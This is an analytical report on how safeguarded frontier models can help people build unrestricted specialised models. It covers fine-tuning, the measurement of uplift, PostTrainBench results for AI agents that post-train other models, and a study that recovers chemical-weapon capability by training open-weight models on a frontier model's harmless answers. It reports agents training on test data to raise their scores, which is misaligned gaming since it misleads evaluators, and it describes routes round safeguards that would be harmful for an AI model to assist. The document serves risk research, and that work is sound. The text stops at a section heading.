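# How safeguarded frontier models can help others build specialised AI models without safeguards

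## How a model that refuses harmful requests can still help build one that does not

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and most people use them through services that their developers run. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and add further checks. These protections limit what the frontier model itself will do, but they do less to stop someone from using it to build a second model, usually smaller and more specialised, that has no protections.

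Suppose the owner of an online shop wants a small model that sorts customer emails by topic. She asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs, to remove the duplicates from a file of old emails and correct the labels. Next she asks for a script that trains a small, freely downloadable model on the cleaned file. Then she has the agent test the trained model on emails held back from training and list its mistakes. The requests would look much the same if the file held medical notes or chess games. All of this is routine programming, and only the purpose of the finished model could make it harmful.

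A year ago, ordinary users could already have a frontier model train another model for them. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, shows Anthropic's model Claude training a small open model on solved programming-contest problems. The user types one sentence naming the model and the dataset. Claude checks the data format, picks the hardware, adapts a training script, submits the job once the user approves the settings, and reports on progress. The run took an estimated twenty minutes and cost about thirty cents. The tutorial gives no test score for the finished model, so it is evidence that an agent can complete the process, but little evidence of how good the resulting model is.

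### Open weights, safeguards and ways to adapt a model

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help: refusals the developer trained into the weights, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on accounts, and monitoring of use.

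Of these, only the trained refusals are part of the downloaded model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a person running a private copy can trivially switch off any filter that came with it, and that nobody can centrally monitor what the copy does. Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, including its refusals, they write, so protective techniques can at best make removal burdensome. An unrestricted model has no working safeguards, because someone removed them or never added them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open text models to be unrestricted.

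Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The shop owner's script does this, and the result is often a specialised model, one that does well in a narrow domain and little else. Fine-tuning an open-weight model costs far less than building a model from scratch, because someone else has already paid to develop the original. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), while Hugging Face put a serious fine-tuning run on a model of three to seven billion weights at 15 to 40 dollars.

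Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An agent framework is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of added software "scaffolding". A framework changes what a model can do without changing its weights.

### Data, training and software

A frontier model can supply training data for someone else's specialised model by writing examples, cleaning and labelling existing ones, or grading another model's attempts. Using the frontier model's own answers as training examples is called distillation.

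A frontier model can also choose a base model, write and run the training script, find out why a run failed, test the result and try again. Professional model builders used to supply this skill, and the model can now supply some of it. PostTrainBench, a benchmark of AI agents that train other models, is designed to measure how much.

A safeguarded frontier model can also write the software around the finished model, such as the agent framework, the connections to outside tools and the interface. Software written for one open-weight model will often run with its successor after small changes, so its owner can benefit from later releases without further help from the frontier model.

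Together these make up tool-building help: assistance with data, training or software for another model, as opposed to direct help with a harmful act.

### What a check on a single request can catch

A trained refusal or an output filter works from the current request and sometimes the rest of the conversation. In the shop owner's case, that means a file with duplicate rows, a training script and a list of test errors. A training script looks the same whatever the data are about, and so does the loop in an agent framework that passes a model's instruction to a tool and returns the result. A filter that blocked such code would block most machine-learning work, including adapting open models to under-resourced minority languages and to medical note-taking, two uses that Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights.

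The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general form of this argument in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email about a deadline and a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, because this kind of misuse doesn't breach any safeguard.

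The essay allowed exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. A reply published that May, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, went further, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model itself, while other measures belong in the system or setting around it. The reply has a point about tool-building help, because when the requested training examples are themselves dangerous instructions, refusing works as well as it would for anyone else who asked for them. The essay's argument is strongest for the other two kinds of help, and for training data in which each line is harmless on its own.

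A developer can also review an account's whole history instead of judging each request alone. AI Snake Oil notes that this is much easier, because an account may hold hundreds of queries and an analyst can spend days on them. Such a review could well catch a person who states a harmful purpose at some point, or whose project makes sense only as a misuse tool. But the history covers only the building of the specialised model, when the requests can all look harmless. Once finished, the model runs on hardware its owner chooses, and any harmful requests go to it, where the developer cannot see them and no one else is checking.

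### Uplift and the choice of baseline

That a frontier model can help with such a project does not settle whether its help matters, since the person might have managed without it. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does with a given AI model than with the best alternative they could have used:

uplift = result with the frontier model − result with the best available alternative

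Organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses it only for help that AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has applied it to changes in performance between model versions, with no human in the comparison.

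The result of the formula depends mostly on the choice of alternative. In an invented example, 20% of people complete a harmful task with no AI, 45% with a free open-weight model as downloaded, and 50% with a specialised model that a frontier model helped them build. The specialised model's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than with no AI, but only 5 points higher than with the open-weight model.

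| Compared with | Success without frontier help | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| A free open-weight model | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 1.1 |

Although the frontier model did the same work in both rows, a reader would conclude from the top row alone that it more than doubled the danger, and from the bottom row alone that it hardly mattered.

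The formula above subtracts one result from the other. The last column instead divides them, following Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A ratio allows comparison across tasks with different scoring. It becomes infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, and they treat such cases as needing the closest scrutiny. When the alternative is already good, a high ratio is hard or impossible to reach. They suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a ratio of five as an example. From a starting point of 20%, a ratio of five requires every participant to succeed. From 45%, the highest possible ratio is 2.2.

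Small differences also take more participants to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect they are testing for, at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting the 30-point difference in the example takes about 60 people in each group, while detecting the 5-point difference takes about 2,600. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find no significant uplift over the open-weight model even if the true uplift were 5 points.

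Both baselines are in use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk in a world where attackers use no language models. Most uplift studies on weapons and cyberattacks compare a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the developer Thinking Machines concluded that releasing its Inkling models would probably not add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two baselines "pre-AI" and "post-AI" and found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which one they mean.

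The stricter baseline moves quickly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK institute (AISI) had put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI treats that gap as preparation time for defenders. The gap can also widen. Two closed models tested in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Any figure for uplift over open-weight models therefore applies only to the time it was measured. In the invented example, if next season's free model reaches 50% by itself, the uplift falls to zero even though the frontier model hasn't changed.

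A falling number of that sort is poor reassurance, because the same people now succeed half the time without frontier help. Suppose six successive open-weight releases each raise the success rate by 5 points, taking it from 20% to 50%. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one may judge every 5-point rise acceptable, even though the total rise is 30 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope to judge open releases only against earlier open releases. The best available alternative is still the right comparison for measuring what a frontier model's help adds. Policymakers also need the comparison with no AI, which shows how far the whole field has moved.

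The best alternative is harder to identify for tool-building help than in the example. The person could have built the same specialised model with help from an open-weight coding model, or could have downloaded an unrestricted model that someone else had prepared. The baseline is whichever of these would serve the person best. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an experimental design that compares people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They also advise researchers to vary fine-tuning and scaffolding, since both may amplify harmful capability, but they treat these as properties of the model under test. None of the three groups uses one model to build a second and then attempts the task with the second.

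### How this differs from direct misuse

In direct misuse, a person asks a frontier model for harmful content, such as weapon instructions or a fraudulent message, or has it carry out part of an attack, such as searching a company's network for weaknesses. In both cases, the model's own output does the harm or leads directly to it. The developer's safeguards apply at each harmful step, and suspending the person's account ends the model's help.

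Once a user has built a specialised model with a frontier model's help, suspending their account comes too late. They can use the specialised model thousands of times, copy it or sell it without using the frontier model again. A phisher who relies on the frontier model directly may also make innocent-looking requests, but must return for every new email, which gives the developer more chances to notice. The distinction can blur if the user builds an agent framework that sends its requests back to the frontier model, since this is direct misuse with extra software and the developer's safeguards apply again.

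A frontier model that refuses reliably can show zero uplift in a test of direct misuse, or even negative uplift if the alternative is an unrestricted model that answers. The same model might still help a good deal in building another model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which discusses developers that judge their own models against rivals', makes the related point that two models with slightly different capabilities could do more harm together than either could alone. A skilled frontier model and an open-weight model that does not refuse would be such a pair.

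Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the frontier model's help adds to what people can already get for free. Developers' pre-release tests may not detect that help, because most examine one model at a time. If the help is substantial, developers and lawmakers have to work out how to respond without also turning away legitimate users like the shop owner.

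## PostTrainBench: AI agents that train other models

Running the training is the best-measured way a frontier model can help someone build another model. PostTrainBench is a test in which an AI agent does that job alone. The agent starts with a raw model, which has completed only the first, general stage of training and can continue text but not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built the test to track how far AI can automate AI research, and published the first results in March in *PostTrainBench*. The test is meant to measure the skill that a would-be builder who has never trained a model lacks, although misuse was not the paper's subject.

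### What the agent gets and how it scores

Each run pairs one of four raw models with one of seven tests. The models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google, and the number before the "B" in each name is the size in billions of weights. The agent has ten hours, internet access and one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour. The agent receives no training data, starter code or suggested settings, and nobody answers questions during the run. It may score trial versions on the test any number of times, but it may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the scoring program, or submit a different model.

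| Test | Task | Raw models | Official releases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 29.2% | 0.23 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 8.5% | 36.2% | 0.22 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Advice in medical conversations | 9.5% | 43.3% | 0.18 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8% | 71.5% | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4% | 87.0% | 0.09 |
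| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3% | 70.2% | 0.09 |
| BFCL | Calling a software function correctly | 1.5% | 85.0% | 0.07 |

The official releases in the table are versions of the same four models that their developers post-trained. The raw models do badly partly because many of their answers are not in the form that the scoring program accepts. This is why they average 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%.

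The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight depends on how far the official releases are ahead of the raw models:

weight = 1 / (official score − raw score), rescaled so that the seven weights sum to 1

On AIME that distance is 27.5 points and on BFCL it is 83.5, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much. The formula has a handy consequence. Making up the whole distance on any one test adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score, whichever test it is. An overall score therefore converts directly into the average share of the distance that the agent has made up:

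share made up = (agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

Here 7.5 and 51.1 are the weighted averages for the raw models and the official releases.

A second AI agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and judges whether the first agent trained on test data or substituted another model. A flagged run gets the raw model's score. Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for training on test data across five agents, including 12 in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. They acknowledge that the judge may flag runs that followed the rules and miss runs that broke them, so its errors can make a published score too low or too high.

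### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the time and the available chip, and tested the unmodified model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved. The agent then searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a training script with a filter to drop any exercise that resembled a test problem.

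The agent first tried to train on about 203,000 examples, which was far too many. The command hit its time limit after nearly six hours, with the training 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. The training finished, but the scoring program then crashed. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra settings file because it also handles images. It downloaded the file and got a score of 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%, and copied the trained model into the submission folder.

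The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. Model fees came to $4.62, and Rank and colleagues put the chip time for any one pairing at up to about $30. For less than $35, and with no human effort after the opening instructions, the agent took a model from useless to mediocre at one kind of programming. An experienced engineer would probably have timed a small batch first and avoided losing more than half the day to one bad estimate. But the agent also recovered from two failures that would have stopped many beginners, the second of which was a missing file and unrelated to machine learning.

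It is harder to say how much Gemma learned about programming. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching raw models to follow instructions and format their answers would be enough to raise the overall score from 7.5% to around 30%. Some of the 37.3% may reflect ability that the raw model already had but could not express in the required form. This hardly matters to someone who wants a working model, but it means that a score can rise steeply without the model gaining much new knowledge.

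### The first results, and the narrow wins

In the March paper, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%. By the conversion above, that is 36% of the distance from the raw score to the official score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous September, scored 9.9%. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, considered whether agents could do this work in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* and answered "yes, but not as well as humans".

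The March scores look weaker still beside a baseline that involved no training. Rank and colleagues also tested the raw models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the fixed chat format, and they scored 18.1%. The best agent scored 5 points higher, and its whole lead came from function calling, where a model has to turn a request into a correctly written command for a piece of software. The agent averaged 75.9% on that test and the prompted raw models 1.7%. The prompted models did slightly better on the other six tests combined, which added 18.0 points to their weighted total and 17.5 to the agent's.

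Agents also beat professional developers most clearly on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own release of that model scored 67%. On SmolLM3-3B, which Hugging Face had trained to use tools, an agent reached 91% against the official 84%. Rank and colleagues list a third win, 33% against 31% on GPQA, but that difference is too small to be conclusive. GPQA has 448 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about 2 points.

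The agents outperformed official post-training because their task was easier. Google was training one model to chat, reason, write in many languages and behave safely, while the agent was training a model only to call functions. The agent had ten chip hours, compared with the thousands that official post-training takes. Rank and colleagues warn that the agent's model is more specialised, and that its win does not mean an agent could produce a good general assistant.

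This matters more for misuse than the overall score does, because someone building a tool for one harmful purpose can accept a model that is poor at everything else. The official releases are free to download, so having an agent train the raw model helps only where the result beats the official one. On most of the seven tests it doesn't, but on function calling with Gemma it scores 22 points higher. A builder could also start from the official release and train that further. The benchmark forbids this, so its scores can't show how much better the result would be.

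The 89% was far above GPT-5.1 Codex Max's average of 30.8% across all its function-calling runs. That average was low in part because the judge repeatedly caught the agent training on data from this test and reset those runs to the raw model's score. If the judge missed a case, the 89% itself could be inflated. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, gives firmer evidence, averaging 94.4% on function calling across all four raw models, above the official average of 85.0%. Other recent agents still fail badly on this test, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 47.1%. Averages also understate what a determined person could get, because someone who needs one working model can pay for several runs and keep the best.

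### Newer versions and the current standings

The official leaderboard has since moved to version 1.2, which dates from September 2026. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 43.8%. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 36.8%.

March's 23.2% and the more recent 43.8% come from different versions of the benchmark with different rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much agents improved in eight months. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the maintainers' July announcement of version 1.1, which hardened the benchmark against cheating, and a set of judging rules in version 1.2 on agents' use of outside AI services. Stricter judging lowers scores even if the agents stay the same. For example, if an agent gets one of the four raw models to 90% on function calling and a new rule disqualifies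 the run, its overall score falls by about 1.7 points. Rank and colleagues also planned to replace tests as agents mastered them and to bring in newer raw models. Because every weight depends on the raw and official scores, a change to either changes the whole scale.

Comparisons within one version of the benchmark are safer, and they also show fast progress. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reproduces official results from the period of version 1.1. GPT-5.4, which was already in the March paper, scores 19.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card OpenAI published in July, scores 36.2%. Small differences are still not very reliable, because Claude Opus 4.8 has 32.9% in that table and 33.8% in Gao and colleagues' table, though both take the figure from the official results.

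OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 used a reduced version of the test, with 12 pairings and five hours for each. Some companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for this kind of research ability.

### Software that makes agents better trainers

All these scores measure a model together with the agent framework that runs it, and the framework can make a large difference. In the March paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own framework, and 7.7% in OpenCode, a free one that works with many models. The OpenCode score is barely above the score with no training at all. Codex and OpenCode are general programming tools, but several groups have since written frameworks specifically for training models.

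*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns what experienced engineers do into fixed procedures for the agent. There are separate procedures for preparing and checking the data, for training, for scoring each trial model, and for keeping a log and planning the next experiment. The training procedure requires a small trial before any large job, which might well have prevented Claude Opus 4.5 from losing six hours. With AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4's score in Codex rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. The weaker, open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about twice as much, rising from 12.1% to 19.6% in OpenCode. Yu and colleagues used an Nvidia H20 instead of the official H100, so these scores are best compared with each other rather than with official results.

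They then removed one procedure at a time, with GPT-5.4 as the agent and Qwen3-4B as the only model it trained. The agent scored 32.6% with the full software and 26.7% with none. The score fell to 29.1% without the data procedure, 24.1% without the log, 24.0% without the scoring procedure and 20.2% without the training procedure. In three of the four cases, the agent did worse with incomplete software than with none. Each figure rests on only seven pairings, so it is uncertain which procedures matter most, but the agent seems to have needed the full set more than any one of them.

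TrainExplorer addresses another weakness, agents' tendency to settle on one approach early and spend the remaining hours adjusting it. Before training starts, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that suit the task. Other agents then propose changes, carry them out and study the results, changing one part of the process at a time so they can tell which change helped. TrainExplorer scored 39.02% running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming framework, scored 31.70% with the same model, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 36.23%. In trials on the smallest raw model, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowered it by 3.6.

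A score of 39.02% is 72% of the way from the raw score to the official one, by the earlier conversion. The system picks the model that scored best during its search, using the same test that determines the final grade. This probably inflates the result slightly, though every agent on the benchmark can do the same.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar effect on three tests. The main agent had a journal of its experiments, a library of notes on common training tools, and a second agent that diagnosed each trial model. With these aids, the main agent closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model, compared with 48.6% without them.

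The most striking case is GLM-4.7, in the comparison table in *TrainExplorer*. It scored 7.5% in the March paper, the same as the raw models score with no training. With ANDES, a tool that generates training data to order and reports on the model's weaknesses, it reached 33.4%. The two figures come from different set-ups, and some of the improvement must come from the data that the tool supplies. Even so, GLM-4.7 looked incapable of this work in March and did it respectably with the right tools, so a low score in a general framework is weak evidence that a model can't train others.

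### From harmless tests to harmful purposes

None of PostTrainBench's seven tests measures a dangerous ability, so the benchmark measures only how well agents train models for harmless tasks. Rank and colleagues did not test whether an agent would refuse to train a model for a harmful purpose. They suggest that future work ask agents to do harmful things during training, such as planting hidden behaviour in the finished model. *TrainExplorer* briefly acknowledges that easier adaptation could also help people produce "models optimized for harmful purposes", but it reports no experiment on this.

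Skills such as repairing a crashed script or shrinking a job to fit the time should carry over. The benchmark also gives agents no reason to add safeguards, which Rank and colleagues do not discuss. The agents start with a raw model that has not been through the stage of training in which developers usually teach refusals, and their instructions mention only the test score. The public data they use may happen to contain some refusals, but many of the finished models are probably unrestricted. Nobody measured this.

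The most likely obstacle for a person with a harmful aim is finding training data. The agents relied heavily on arithmetic problems, programming exercises and examples of function calls, all of which are plentiful online. Yu and colleagues examined which of GPT-5.4's actions preceded an improvement. Choosing public data close to the test did best, preceding a gain on 8 of 26 occasions, compared with 1 of 35 for training on pairs of better and worse answers, a more sophisticated method. A person with a harmful aim may find no similar data to download and would have to obtain the examples some other way. *TrainExplorer* lists a related limitation, that its library may offer too little guidance in specialised fields with few published papers.

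Another difficulty is that an agent needs a score it can compute within minutes, because it improves a model by trying something, measuring the result and trying again. Some cyberattack tasks can be scored this way, since a program either runs or fails, but a laboratory procedure or a long fraud can't. The benchmark offers some evidence that vaguer goals are harder. TrainExplorer's models closed 87% of the gap to the official releases in school arithmetic, but only 49% in creative writing, where another AI model does the grading. But a clear score helps only if the small model can learn the task. The models did worst, at 35%, in competition mathematics, even though every answer there is either right or wrong.

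The small models and simple function-calling test also limit what the results can show. All four raw models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the function-calling test uses the simplest section of its source, with one short command at a time. A high score on that test shows that a model can operate a tool when told to, but not that it can plan a long operation or recover when a step fails. Larger open-weight models could do more, but training them usually takes several chips working together, which no agent had to manage here. Epoch AI treats the overall score as a measure of broad competence at post-training in its page on *PostTrainBench*, because the score covers several models and tests. That seems right for small models trained for one goal at a time.

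The benchmark also has no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift, but the agents' scores suggest that people who can't program would gain most. They could now get a working training run for the price of a restaurant meal. An experienced engineer would save a day and might get a worse model.

### Closed agents and open-weight agents

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access. Because a person could always use an open-weight agent for the same job, the benchmark's closest measure of what closed models add is their lead over open-weight ones. Each row below compares two agents tested on the same version of the benchmark or in the same experiment.

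| Setting | Closed agent | Open-weight agent | Closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 23.2% | GLM-5, 13.9% | 9.3 points |
| Yu and colleagues, OpenCode alone | GPT-5.4, 19.7% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12.1% | 7.6 points |
| Yu and colleagues, OpenCode with AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4, 23.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 19.6% | 3.8 points |
| Gao and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.5, 27.8% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 36.4% | −8.6 points |
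| Official board, version 1.2, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 43.8% | GLM-5.3-Flash, 36.8% | 7.0 points |

The negative figure should be read with caution, because GPT-5.5 was no longer the best closed model by November, and Gao and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort but ran DeepSeek's model at the maximum. DeepSeek's agent also used a larger open model as a teacher in 10 runs, which the rules allow, while GPT-5.5 never did. The row still shows that an open-weight agent can do this work better than a closed model that was near the top of the leaderboard in the spring.

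Specialised software also narrows the lead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 19.6% with AutoTrainess, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 19.7% without it. With TrainExplorer, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol had only a general framework and might have regained its lead with the same software.

Gao and colleagues taught a much smaller model to train other models. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had stronger models work through them, and kept 324 recorded sessions that used sound methods and produced a measurable gain. They then fine-tuned an open-weight model of 35 billion weights on the recordings. The number of pairings in which it completed at least one training run rose from 15 to all 28. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, level with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same set-up, although the models that supplied the recordings were weaker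 than GLM-5.2. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the practice tasks closely resemble the benchmark, and Gao and colleagues say that they have not yet covered longer and more open-ended research. They also downloaded useful datasets in advance for every agent and used a less powerful chip than the official one. The recordings and code are public, so anyone can now repeat the work without a closed model.

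If every closed developer stopped its models from training other models, a builder who had relied on Claude Opus 5.5 could switch to GLM-5.3-Flash and would lose 7 points on this benchmark. If the raw models still score about 7.5%, the open-weight agent achieves roughly four fifths of the closed agent's improvement. The shop owner who wants her emails sorted would face the same loss as the person the restriction was meant to stop, and she is much more likely to give up because she has less reason to look for a way around it. On these numbers, the benefit of a blanket restriction does not seem to justify the harm to legitimate users.

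The 7-point gap may understate the lead of closed models. Claude Fable 5 refused some of the benchmark's work, so the leaderboard reflects what models were willing to do as well as what they could do. A builder who switches to an open-weight agent also has to run it on rented hardware or find a company that hosts it, which takes some skill and leaves some trace. The benchmark also gives agents only ten hours to train a small model. Closed agents could be far ahead on projects that last for weeks and use larger models, where early mistakes do more damage and a good score is harder to define. Restricting only work on that scale would also spare most ordinary users.

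## What an open-weight model gains from a safeguarded model's harmless answers

The agents in PostTrainBench could download training data, but someone with a harmful aim may not be able to. Although a frontier model will refuse to write harmful examples, it will usually write harmless ones from the same field. To measure how much these harmless examples help, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and then tested the models on hazardous questions about chemical weapons.

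The open-weight models in the study no longer refused requests, but they lacked the chemistry knowledge to answer well. The frontier model had more of that knowledge but refused harmful requests. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, wanted to know how much of the frontier model's skill the open-weight models could gain from its harmless answers.

### Performance gap recovered

The study's main measure uses three scores on the same hazardous tasks: the open-weight model's score before training (weak), its score after training (tuned), and the score of a frontier model whose refusals the researchers had bypassed (strong). The strong score shows how well the frontier model would do if it didn't refuse.

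performance gap recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

This calculation is the same as the one for the share of the gap made up in PostTrainBench, but it uses a frontier model that doesn't refuse instead of the official releases. A negative result means that training made the model worse. The scores in this table are invented.

| Case | Weak | Tuned | Strong | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
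| Starting example | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Better open-weight model | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Better frontier model as yardstick | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 25% |

The model in the middle row improved only a fifth as much as the one above it, but its percentage is the same because the gap it had to close was smaller. The tuned model in the bottom row is exactly as good as the one in the top row, but its percentage is lower because it is measured against a stronger model. Such a percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which two models define the gap. It compares the tuned model with the same model before training and, unlike uplift, doesn't involve a person.

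### Grading answers that nobody can try out

Kaunismaa and colleagues did not test the chemical-weapon instructions in a laboratory, so the scores depend on how well a grader can judge text. They used two grading methods.

The older grading method, called a rubric, counts keywords. Researchers collect many good answers from a strong model, note which technical terms and values recur, and check how many of them appear in the answer under test. This method takes few resources and is consistent, but an answer can contain all the right words and still put the steps in an impossible order.

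In the newer method, anchored comparison, a judge model compares the answer with reference answers from strong models on three or four subgoals of the task, looking at accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense together. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The judge can make chemistry mistakes, so the researchers averaged its scores over several references and repeated runs.

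The researchers checked both methods against experts on chemical weapons, who judged which answer would be more useful in each of 120 pairs from four of the eight tasks. Anchored comparison picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time, and keyword counting did so 75% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time, so the keywords added very little beyond length. Because longer answers tend to score better under either method, the researchers later took steps to keep answer lengths similar in nearly all their experiments.

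In another check, a model inserted realistic errors into good answers. Anchored comparison lowered the score for 50.9% of the errors, and keyword counting did so for 10.5%.

A third check used published procedures for making harmless compounds, all vetted by expert chemists. Anchored comparison scored these procedures 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same tasks 2.6 and Llama's 0.8, which is the order a good grading method should produce. Keyword counting found about 40% of the expected terms in the published procedures, no more than in Llama's answers, but 82% in Claude's. The keywords had been taken from strong models' answers, so keyword counting measured similarity to a strong model's writing more than correctness.

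Anchored comparison is clearly the better of the two methods, and the results below use it except where keywords are mentioned. It still missed about half of the planted errors, which matters because one wrong solvent can ruin a whole procedure.

### How much the harmless answers helped

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, recovered 38.8% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most of the four open-weight models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered 24.7%. Keyword counting gave 61.5% for the larger Llama, so relying on keywords alone would have made the effect look about 1.6 times as large.

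The researchers also trained the models on roughly similar amounts of two other materials. They used open chemistry textbooks to test whether public information would work as well, and the open-weight model's own answers to test whether the training process was enough by itself. Training on either one gave small gains or made the models worse, so the frontier model's answers evidently contributed something that these sources did not.

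These baselines don't show that a closed frontier model was necessary, because none of them used answers from a stronger open-weight model. The researchers considered one open-weight model good enough to write some of their reference answers, so it might also have made a decent teacher. The 38.8% figure therefore measures what the training achieved, and the part that depended on a safeguarded model could be much smaller.

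The same Llama model recovered more of the gap, 71.1%, when the answers came from the newer Claude 4 Opus. Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, each newer model the researchers tried brought a further gain, so someone could repeat the process after a new release and get a better model without any new skill.

The 71.1% average is still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't mean that Llama came within 30% of Claude 4 Opus. Results also varied widely between tasks. On one task, the tuned model recovered about 180%, well past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level. If all eight tasks counted equally, the other seven would average about 56%. With more training data, performance on some tasks kept improving up to the largest amount tried, while on others it levelled off early.

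### What the model learned

Llama might have learned only Claude's style, which could raise its scores from a judge model without improving the chemistry. To test this, the researchers trained Llama on harmless answers from subjects more and less closely related to the hazardous tasks. Training on the closest subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, a near neighbour 28.6%, biology 16.9%, and two more distant areas of chemistry 11.2% and 7.4%.

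The answers had much the same length and layout in every subject, so style alone can't explain the higher figures, though it may well explain part of the lower ones. The 5-point difference between the two closest subjects is within the margin of error, and biology's figure was higher than the one for other areas of chemistry, which shows that closeness is hard to judge in advance. But overall the figures fall steeply as the subjects become more distant, and Kaunismaa and colleagues see some hope in this for defenders, who might need to restrict only a narrow range of harmless material.

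The researchers also tested whether training added factual knowledge by comparing how often the model named a correct overall method on four tasks, with 40 answers per task before training and 40 after. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on the other two. Training could therefore add a hazardous fact that nobody had put in the data, but it could also erase one. Much of the improvement probably came from handling details better, since the tuned model generally used the correct method as well as or better than before training when the researchers supplied it. Its gains were smallest on the tasks that depend most on knowing the right reactions.

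### How much the safeguards held back

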